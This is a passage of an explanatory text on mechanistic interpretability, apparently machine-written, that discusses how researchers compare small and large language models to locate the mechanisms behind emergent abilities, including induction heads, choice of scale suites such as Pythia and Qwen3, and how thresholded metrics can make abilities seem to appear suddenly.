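# Comparing small models that fail with large models that succeed to locate emergent mechanisms

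## Background: model sizes, emergent abilities and circuits

Large language models come in families whose members share a design and differ mainly in size. A small model often fails at a task, such as adding three-digit numbers, that a larger one in the same family performs well. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, can compare the two models to look for the internal difference that explains the gap. The small model may lack a component, or it may have a weaker form of it. The gap may also come from many small changes, none of which matters much alone.

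### Inside a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each token from those before it. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. Training adjusts them to reduce the training loss, which is higher when the model assigns less probability to the actual next token.

Most current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe this design as a stack of layers that all read from, and add to, a shared residual stream. The stream consists of one long list of numbers for each token position, and it starts out as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones.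 Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their results to what is already there:

stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

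At each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It multiplies the query at the current position with the key at each position so far to give that position a score. The higher the score, the more of that position's value the head copies to the current position. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head copies from, and values determine what it copies. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that researchers can study these two functions separately.

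A larger model usually differs from a smaller one in several ways at once. In one series of models that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the smallest has 4 layers, a residual stream 512 numbers wide and 13 million parameters. The largest has 40 layers, a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide and 13 billion parameters. If only the largest can do something, the cause could be its depth, its width, its number of heads or what it learned with them.

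### Circuits, and how researchers find them

A mechanism is the set of internal parts and their interactions that produces a behaviour. Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a small subnetwork that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when they disrupt the rest of the model. A circuit is always defined relative to a task. Barez and colleagues explain that, in practice, researchers define the task by a set of example prompts and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on them.

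Researchers often use three tools to search for circuits, and the tools support conclusions of different strength. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

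Ablation is an intervention, so it can show that a model uses a component. The researcher replaces the component's output with zero, or with its average over many texts, and checks whether performance drops. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly better because zero is not inherently a neutral value for an activation. Both methods are imprecise because a component may carry several kinds of information, and ablation destroys them all together.

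Activation patching, which replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run, is more selective. To find which part of a model supplies the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest running the model on "The Louvre is in" and saving its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites one component's output with the saved version. A useful measure of the effect is the logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". If the difference falls, the component carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and call for a location, so patching components that handle only those features doesn't change the result. Using activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model represents the language.

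The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Copying activations from a successful run into a failing one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the failing run into the successful one tests whether the original activations are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an output that requires two parts. Breaking either part ruins the output, but repairing only one does not restore it, so a researcher who tried only the repair could wrongly conclude that neither part matters.

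### What "emergent ability" means

The standard term "emergent abilities" comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects examples from the model families of the time. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters did no better than chance when given one worked example, but Google's later PaLM, with 540 billion, beat chance.

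It is easy to read three different claims into such results, and each needs its own evidence.

One is that the ability is absent below some size. This concerns only behaviour, and it holds only for a given family of models on a given test. The arithmetic scores above rose at 13 billion parameters in one family and at 68 billion in another. Wei and colleagues cautioned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data, for instance, might let a smaller model acquire it.

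Another is that the ability appears suddenly. The one-sentence definition does not require this, but Wei and colleagues added that emergent abilities show a characteristic curve, with performance near chance up to a threshold of scale and well above chance afterwards. Later texts have made the jump part of the definition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, defines emergent abilities as capabilities that "appear suddenly" past a certain scale. Three-digit addition is a much-cited example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Researchers dispute whether such curves reflect a jump in the model or an effect of the scoring.

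The last claim is that a new mechanism appears along with the ability. Wei and colleagues measured outputs, so their results don't show whether this is true. Krakauer and colleagues think this claim should be central, and would reserve the word "emergence" for cases in which success at a task comes with new, simplified internal representations. They don't think the change has to be abrupt.

Either of these claims can be true without the other. A large model might run the same mechanism as a small one with fewer errors, so an ability could be absent below some size even though no new mechanism forms above it. A new mechanism might also improve results only slightly at first and leave no visible jump. Looking inside a failing model and a succeeding one can test the claim about mechanisms, which scores alone cannot settle.

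### The simplest case: one layer against two

In one well-understood case, the models that fail and the models that succeed differ by a single layer. The task is to continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then occurs again, the model should predict B ([A][B] … [A] → [B]). An induction head is an attention head that does this by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, but found none in models with one layer.

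To see why, suppose A is at position 5, B at position 6, and A again at position 20. A head at position 20 has to fetch B from position 6, so it must give position 6 a high score. The head would have to identify position 6 by the A just before it. But in the first layer, the residual stream at position 6 encodes only B and, in some designs, the position, so the key there is the same whichever token precedes it. The head can easily match the A at position 20 with the A at position 5, but it would then fetch A, which is the wrong answer.

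A second layer removes the obstacle, because its heads can use what first-layer heads have written:

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" copies to each position information about the token just before it. The stream at position 6 now holds both B and the fact that A came before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its key at position 6 from the copied information about A. Its query at position 20 also encodes A. The two match, and position 6 gets a high score.
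3. The head takes its value at position 6 from the encoding of B and writes it to position 20, which raises the logit for B.

The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Elhage and colleagues checked this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, although statistics about which words usually follow which couldn't help.

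One-layer models do copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the weights of a one-layer model and showed that it amounts to two kinds of statistics: which token tends to follow the current one, and which tends to follow it given that some other token occurred earlier. Ten of the model's 12 heads raise the probability of tokens that have already appeared, but only where those tokens would be plausible anyway. This method produces characteristic errors. For example, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely. One-layer models do not record which token followed which earlier in the current text.

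### Testing the explanation

Olsson and colleagues tested this account on models that differed mainly in depth. They trained transformers with one to six layers, with and without MLPs, all with 12 heads per layer and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. They measured how much a model gains from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. In every model with at least two layers, the gain rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Induction heads formed during the same period. The one-layer models developed no induction heads and showed little of this gain.

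The new behaviour also produced predictable errors. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" the first two times, and "Potter" follows it the third time. Models became worse at predicting "Potter" once induction heads had formed, because they now predicted a third "Dursley".

Timing is only a correlation, and a second layer brings more heads and more parameters as well as the chance to combine heads. A change of architecture allowed Olsson and colleagues to separate these. In their "smeared key" models, each head blends the key at every position with the key at the position before:

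new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The key at position 6 can now reflect the A at position 5 without relying on an earlier layer. With this change, a one-layer model showed the abrupt gain, and a two-layer model showed it sooner than before. The change adds only 12 parameters to a one-layer model with 12 heads, so model size cannot explain why the ordinary one-layer model lacked the gain.

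Ablation supports the same conclusion. When Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from the small models without MLPs, almost all of the gain from earlier text depended on induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the gain slightly, because induction could then help with tokens that the model had previously predicted by other means. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication in two-layer models. Scherlis replaced the learned attention of the previous-token head with attention to exactly the previous token, which recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the head. A similarly idealised induction head recovered about 65%, and letting it also match on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The simple account therefore fits the previous-token head almost perfectly but leaves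 out part of what the induction head does.

All this causal evidence comes from small models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale series, so the evidence does not show whether induction heads also drive learning from examples in larger models.

### What can be proved

The argument about keys shows that a single head in the first layer cannot be an induction head, but it does not rule out a one-layer model solving the task in some other way, perhaps by spreading the work over many heads. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024), Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved that a one-layer transformer can solve the task on texts of n tokens only if h × m × p grows at least in proportion to n, where h is the number of heads, m the width of the embedding and p the number of bits of precision. The theorem allows any computation on each position after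 the attention step, so adding an MLP does not help. A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads and a fixed width, with precision that grows as the logarithm of n.

The proof treats the model's computation as a message between two people. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants one of them, but Alice does not know which. Only Alice may send a message, and it must be at least k bits long, because otherwise two different lists would produce the same message. The proof then puts Alice's bits into a text, with a token from Bob before each one: a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before every other. The text ends with another question mark. The induction task is to predict the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

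In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the end of this text is a weighted average over positions, and the weight of a position depends only on the token there and on the final token. Alice can therefore compute her share of the average without knowing Bob's tokens. She sends him the result for every head, which takes a number of bits proportional to h × m × p, and he adds his own share to get the answer. Since Alice must send at least k bits, h × m × p cannot be too small relative to k. This method would not work if there were an earlier layer, because the stream at each of Alice's positions could already contain information about the token Bob had placed before it.

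The theorem describes how requirements grow with the length of the text, and implies little about a particular model at a particular length. The one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads and a width of 768. The product, 9,216, is more than the 8,192 tokens the models could read at once, so the theorem does not rule out some roundabout method of solving the task, though training did not find one. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) makes the related point that bounds of this type describe trade-offs between resources, and do not establish that a given number of heads fails at every width and precision.

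Even so, this case is unusually clean because researchers can derive the obstacle from the architecture before training anything, name the missing operation, and supply it with a dozen extra parameters. Other tasks may also have a minimum depth. Wei and colleagues suggested that a problem requiring a certain number of sequential steps might need a comparable number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval task that transformers cannot solve without enough layers, and offers this as a possible explanation of emergent abilities. But that task was built for the purpose, so it does not show that arithmetic or word meaning works the same way. Even the smallest of Olsson and colleagues' full-scale models, with 4 layers, forms induction heads, so the lack of a second layer cannot explain why it fails at tasks that the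 40-layer model in the same series can do.

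## Choosing the models to compare

Olsson and colleagues could trace a failure to a missing layer because they trained the models themselves and varied little besides depth. Few researchers can afford to train models large enough to learn arithmetic or answer questions about the world, so they usually compare models that someone else has released. Such models often differ in more than size, and any of those other differences could explain why one fails and the other succeeds. The safest choice is a scale suite, a set of models that differ in size but are built to be as similar as possible in other ways.

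### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Differences in training data are easy to mistake for effects of size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which Meta added the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8k and MATH, to the last phase of pretraining. The model with 8 billion parameters improved by 24.0% on GSM8k and 6.4% on MATH, while the one with 405 billion hardly improved. Part of the original gap between them therefore came from the small model's lack of training on such problems. If a developer gave such data only to its larger models, the resulting gap would look like an effect of size.

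The amount of training data matters too. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) on 2 trillion tokens and the largest (27 billion) on 14 trillion. If only the largest can do a task, the smallest may have had too few parameters to learn it or been trained on too little data.

Data order matters most when researchers compare models partway through training. If two models are trained on the same texts in different orders, only one may have processed the relevant texts by the time of the comparison. Order may matter less for finished models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, found that a passage's position in the training data did not affect how likely a model was to memorise it, though order could still affect other kinds of learning.

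The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can change the task. Gemma 3's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so 347 becomes three tokens. A model whose tokenizer kept 347 whole would have to learn which digits that token contains before it could add column by column. Models in one family usually share a tokenizer, so this problem arises mainly when researchers compare models from different families.

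Post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, can outweigh a large difference in size. Among instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters scored 55.6 on the MATH benchmark, while Gemma 3 with 4 billion scored 75.6. Google attributes much of Gemma 3's mathematical ability to a new post-training method. Comparing base models, which have had no post-training, or models that have all had the same kind of post-training is therefore safer.

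A larger model needs more layers, wider layers or both, so its architecture cannot exactly match the smaller model's. Developers can still keep the type of attention and the model's proportions the same across sizes, but many do not.

### Pythia

Biderman and colleagues built Pythia for research on how models change with size and training, and put consistency ahead of performance. Pythia has models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers trained all eight on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a collection of mostly English text, using the same data order and batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters). They also trained a second copy of the suite on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate texts.

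For each model, the group released 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training: one from before the first step, ten from the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. The training data is also public, so a researcher can look up exactly which data a model had been trained on by any checkpoint.

The shapes of the models are less regular than their training. In the table below, head size is the residual stream width divided by the number of heads per layer.

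| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Head size | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19 million | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 48 |
| 160M | 85 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 144 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 384 |
| 1B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 128 |
| 1.4B | 1.2 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 384 |
| 2.8B | 2.5 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 1,024 |
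| 6.9B | 6.4 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 1,440 |

The 1B model has an unusual shape for its size, with fewer layers than the 410M model and a third as many heads, each four times as wide. A plot of the number of heads in a circuit against model size could therefore dip at 1B for reasons unrelated to the task. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, also falls with size, from 0.001 to 0.00012.

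A model's size depends on whether you count its embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. Embeddings make up most of the 70M model's parameters. The largest model is about 170 times the size of the smallest by total parameters, but about 600 times without embeddings. Biderman and colleagues recommend the count without embeddings for most analyses.

Some of the irregularities are useful because they produce pairs of models that differ in few respects. The 2.8B and 6.9B models have the same number of layers and heads but different widths. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used this pair to study how models handle sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", in which "who" is the object of "liked". Using activation patching, they found that Pythia models with more layers connect the two words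 in earlier layers. The 2.8B and 6.9B models gave similar results, so they concluded that width does not affect this mechanism. One pair is limited evidence for that conclusion, especially since the two models also differ in head size and learning rate, but comparing the 1B and 6.9B models could not have separated the effect of width from that of depth.

### Small models made from large ones

Pythia's models are consistent, but newer families such as Qwen3 can do things that no Pythia model can. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia's. However, the developers of newer families often use their large models to improve the small ones.

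One way to do this is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to possible next tokens. Another is pruning, in which the developer cuts parts out of a trained model and then trains the remainder further. The technical reports describe the following uses:

| Family | Sizes | Training tokens | Use of larger models to make smaller ones |
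|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | about 300 billion at every size | none |
| Qwen3 (dense models) | 0.6B to 32B | about 36 trillion at every size | distillation into 0.6B to 14B during post-training |
| Gemma 3 | 1B to 27B | 2 to 14 trillion, rising with size | distillation at every size, in pretraining and post-training |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | about 15 trillion | the 405B model helped improve the others in post-training |
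| Llama 3.2 (text models) | 1B, 3B | up to 9 trillion | pruning from Llama 3.1 8B, then distillation from 8B and 70B |

For Qwen3, the base models are a better choice than the finished ones because distillation happens during post-training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) presents distillation as a substitute for the longer post-training that the largest models received. If the finished 14B model fails at a task that the 32B model performs, the cause could be this difference in post-training. The base models are more alike, although Alibaba chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each. The three smallest models also use one embedding table for both input and output, while the larger ones use two.

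All Gemma 3 models were trained with distillation, so distillation alone does not set the small ones apart. The 1B model differs from the others in that it has no vision encoder, has a shorter context window, and uses 302 million of its parameters for embeddings.

The Llama 3.2 models are the hardest to place in a comparison by size. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) explains that Meta made the 1B and 3B models by removing parts of the previous release's 8B model in a single step. Meta then trained them to match the outputs of the 8B and 70B models to recover lost performance. The model card, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, gives a token count, but that count doesn't include the training of the original 8B model.

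Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, so if a researcher finds the same circuit in both, the small model may have kept it from the large one. The finding would show that a model with 1 billion parameters can run the mechanism, but not that it could have learned it from text. If the circuit is missing from the small model, pruning may have destroyed it, and a model of that size trained from scratch might still have one.

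Distillation raises the same doubt in a milder form, and researchers cannot correct for it by a fixed amount. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports controlled training runs in which even teachers weaker than the student helped, and larger teachers were not always better. In one comparison, a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher produced a better student than an 8-billion-parameter one. The benefit may also depend on the task, since *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports that distillation helped reasoning more than factual recall. A distilled family could therefore acquire reasoning at an unusually small size while its factual recall improved with size much as usual.

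### Attention type as a rival explanation

In standard multi-head attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models save memory by using grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that a model's type of attention predicts circuit concentration better than its number of parameters does.

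The study tests three Pythia models, which use standard attention, and three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, on three tasks. In indirect object identification, the model should complete "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary". The other two tasks are induction and factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is". Venkatesh ablated each attention head alone to rank the heads by importance, then removed heads one after another until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The fewer removals this took, the more concentrated the circuit. The counts for factual recall below use only facts that all three models in a family recalled correctly.

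| Model | Attention | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | standard | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | grouped | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The Pythia and Qwen2.5 families barely overlap in how concentrated their induction circuits are, and size has no consistent effect within either family. A researcher who compared Pythia 1.4B with Qwen2.5 7B would see a much more concentrated circuit in the larger model and might wrongly attribute the difference to size.

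The evidence that attention is the cause is weaker. All the models with standard attention are Pythia models and all those with grouped-query attention are Qwen2.5 models, so for this question the six models are closer to two independent samples than six. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in data, tokenizer and training method, and that isolating the effect would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. The factual prompts also differed, since Pythia models completed sentences while Qwen2.5 models answered questions.

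The counts are not quite comparable. A single removal does more damage in Qwen2.5 7B simply because removing one shared set of keys and values disables seven heads at once. The counts also depend heavily on the choice of facts. Pythia 6.9B needed 93 removals on the shared facts but only 4 on the full set of facts it knew. And Pythia 160M could not do the induction task even before any removals, so its count of "more than 20" is not evidence of a spread-out circuit.

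In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both indirect objects and facts is in the first layer. Later layers build on that layer's output, so removing the head might disrupt the model's processing in general, even if the head is not a circuit for either task. Venkatesh removed other heads as a control and found no such damage, but this does not rule out the possibility that many tasks depend on the first-layer head. The study also reports that factual recall reorganises abruptly between 0.5B and 1.5B. That claim rests on a single comparison between two sizes, and the text gives eight removals for the 0.5B model while the table gives one.

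Despite these weaknesses, the study is a good reason to keep the type of attention the same. Choosing models from one family may not be enough. All the dense Qwen3 models have eight sets of keys and values per layer, but the number of heads rises from 16 in the 0.6B model to 64 in the 32B model, so each set serves two heads in the smallest model and eight in the largest. If Venkatesh is right about the mechanism, this alone could make Qwen3 circuits appear more concentrated as the models get larger.

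### What varies along with size

Using one well-controlled suite removes many of these problems, but models of different sizes still differ in several ways at once. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* when they tested whether five Pythia models, from 70M to 1.4B parameters, use different circuits to copy rare and common words. Each model saw a sequence of words, some unrelated words, and then the start of the sequence again, and had to supply the next word. An automated method extracted 75 circuits, three for each of five word samples in each model. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections but were largely interchangeable.

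The group found that the choice of model accounted for 92.3% of the variance in how well the circuits worked, and word frequency for 3.4%. The first figure covers everything that differs among the five models, not only size. Bayat Makou and colleagues list the number of possible connections, the amount of redundancy and baseline performance on the task, and state that five models are too few to separate them. They think baseline performance is probably the main factor. The 70M model copied correctly only 30% to 67% of the time, depending on word frequency, while all the others reached at least 92.9%.

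The 1B model, for example, has only about 10,000 possible connections because it has few layers and heads, while the 410M model has about 81,000. The 1B circuits had roughly 900 connections and the 410M circuits roughly 3,500, but the 1B circuits look less selective because they kept 9.1% of the possible connections, against 4.4% in the 410M model. On several measures the 1B model resembled the 160M model, which has a similar number of possible connections.

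Pooling the models can also create correlations that exist in none of them. For each circuit, Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the share of the model's connections that the circuit kept, and the share of the circuit's connections that appeared for every word sample. The two measures had a correlation of 0.96 across all the circuits, but an average correlation of only 0.01 within the five individual models. The pooled correlation arose because small models scored high on both measures and large models scored low on both, an example of Simpson's paradox. Pooled correlations vanished or reversed within models for 47 of the 80 pairs of measures that related a circuit's structure to its performance, and for 66 of the 80 that related its structure to the model's internal representations.

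A study can guard against this by calculating each correlation within each model before combining the results. For claims about model size, the number of independent observations is the number of models, so seventy-five circuits from five models count as five observations.

### How precisely a suite can locate a first appearance

If a model with 0.6 billion parameters fails and one with 4 billion succeeds, the ability first appears somewhere between those sizes, which differ by almost a factor of seven. Testing Qwen3's 1.7B model as well narrows the range to a factor of 2.8 if that model succeeds, or 2.4 if it fails. In Llama 3.1, the step from 8B to 70B is almost a factor of nine. Pythia's steps are mostly smaller, but the number of non-embedding parameters grows by a factor of 4.5 between its two smallest models.

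A wide gap in size also makes it hard to tell a sudden jump from steady improvement, since a failure at 0.6B and a success at 4B are compatible with either. More than one property may change within the gap. Between Qwen3's 1.7B and 4B models, the number of layers rises from 28 to 36 and the number of heads per layer doubles. The 0.6B and 1.7B models have the same number of layers and of heads per layer, so a first success at 1.7B would point more clearly to width. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) lists widths of 1,024 for the 0.6B model and 2,560 for the 4B model, so comparing only those two would change width, depth and heads together.

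The boundary is also uncertain because a seed number determines the random choices in training, and a run with a different seed might succeed at a size where this one failed. A precise estimate would require several runs at several sizes near the boundary, and developers rarely release those.

### Ordering models by something other than parameters

Training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training, takes account of both size and data. A standard estimate is:

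training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches Meta's figure. Ordering the Pythia models by compute or by parameters gives the same result because they were all trained on the same number of tokens. The two orders can differ when the number of tokens varies. By this estimate, training Qwen3 0.6B took about six times as much compute as training Pythia 12B, which has 20 times as many parameters. If the Qwen3 model succeeded where the Pythia model failed, the result would look like a reversal by parameters but not by compute. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but took about 190 times as much compute to train, so the gaps in compute between sizes are larger than the model names suggest.

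Training compute doesn't account for data quality, which affects how useful each calculation is. It also works badly for models made from other models. The figure for Llama 3.2 1B would have to include some of the compute used to train its parent and teacher models, and there is no obvious way to decide how much.

Training loss measures how well a model predicts text more directly than size does. Du and colleagues (2024) found that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a threshold, largely regardless of size. Researchers can also control for loss by comparing a small model with an earlier checkpoint of a large one that has the same loss. If only the large model succeeds, general skill at prediction does not explain the difference. But per-token losses are comparable only between models that use the same tokenizer and are measured on the same text. Loss is also an average over all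 kinds of text, so two models with equal loss may differ greatly in a narrow skill such as addition.

Another option is to compare checkpoints of one model from before and after it first succeeds. The architecture and tokenizer are identical, and each head in the earlier checkpoint corresponds to the same head in the later one, which isn't true of models of different sizes. Pythia's regular checkpoints are only about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so researchers can also time the change precisely. Kumon and Yanaka compared six checkpoints of Pythia models. For embedded questions such as "knows who the teacher liked", the signal in the residual stream was close to its final strength by step 4,000. For a rarer construction that relies on the same mechanism ("Who the dancer is listening to is …"), the signal was still below its final strength at step 10,000.

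Such a comparison shows what changes when a model acquires an ability, but not why a smaller model never does. To study that, researchers need checkpoints from models of several sizes. Biderman and colleagues used the Pythia checkpoints to test whether models do better on questions whose terms occur often in the training data. This correlation appeared only after step 65,000, almost halfway through training, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The finished models alone would have shown that the correlation depends on size but not that it appears late in training, and the checkpoints of one small model would have shown almost no correlation.

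## How the choice of score can make an ability seem to appear suddenly

A researcher comparing a model that fails with one that succeeds first has to decide what counts as failing. Many benchmarks use a thresholded metric, which marks each answer as a pass or a fail. A continuous metric, such as the probability the model assigns to the right answer, also measures partial progress. The same models can therefore seem to gain an ability abruptly under a thresholded metric but gradually under a continuous one.

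### Exact match

Exact match gives one point if every token of an answer is right and none otherwise. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For an answer of 10 tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
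|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.107 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.349 |

If these rows were five models of increasing size, each would make one fewer mistake than the last, but a plot of exact match would be almost flat for the first three and then rise sharply. When p is 0.5, raising it by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the exact-match score. When p is 0.9, the same improvement adds about 4 points.

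Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, connected this formula to model size. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

loss per token = (c/N)^α, where c and α are positive constants

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, so p = exp(−(c/N)^α), and the chance of an exact match is exp(−L × (c/N)^α). Setting this to one half gives the size at which a model gets half the answers right:

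N = c × (L / ln 2)^(1/α)

If α were 0.5, a 10-token answer would need a model 100 times as large as a one-token answer would, even though the two cases differ only in the length of the answer.

Real errors are not independent. When a model adds two numbers, for example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. When errors tend to occur together, exact match is higher than p^L, and it would equal p if the tokens of an answer were always all right or all wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but their formula still produces curves that look much like the published ones.

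A small test exaggerates the effect. If a model's true success rate is 0.001, it will fail every question on a 100-question test about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). A researcher would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A score of zero on 100 questions only makes it unlikely that the true rate is above 3%. A model that gets 70% of its tokens right could therefore score zero on 100 questions with 10-token answers.

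### Choosing between two answers

The same problem occurs with short answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers of one token each. The right answer's logit minus the wrong one's equals the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the log-odds rise with size across four models, from −2 to −1, 1 and 2. If we count only these two answers, the probability of the right one rises from 0.12 to 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. A multiple-choice test records only which answer the model prefers, so the first two models fail and the last two pass. The score changes where the log-odds cross zero, though nothing special needs to happen inside the model at that point.

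On a whole benchmark, accuracy jumps only if many questions cross zero at about the same model size. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, they cross at different sizes and accuracy rises gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a graded score can shift smoothly with scale while the share of results above a fixed threshold changes sharply.

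### Testing the "mirage" explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. First, they asked four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped abruptly as the models grew. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure the models improved steadily with size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly in line with the p^L prediction.

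This is good evidence that the small models' scores of zero hid real progress, but weaker evidence that the progress was smooth. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a jump could have occurred between those two sizes.

The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. In an existing hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, over 92% of those from BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This share could partly reflect how often BIG-Bench uses these two metrics, although Schaeffer and colleagues point out that many tasks have several metrics. Google's LaMDA models showed a jump in multiple-choice accuracy on some tasks, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored those tasks with the Brier score, a continuous measure of error in the model's probabilities.

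Lastly, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when a point required several correct classifications in a row. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

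Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper makes a more cautious claim, that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

### Tipping points that survive a change of metric

Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other researchers did not think this settled the matter. One objection is that the thresholded score is often what people care about. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a smooth curve for the number of correct digits does not by itself predict when a model will become useful.

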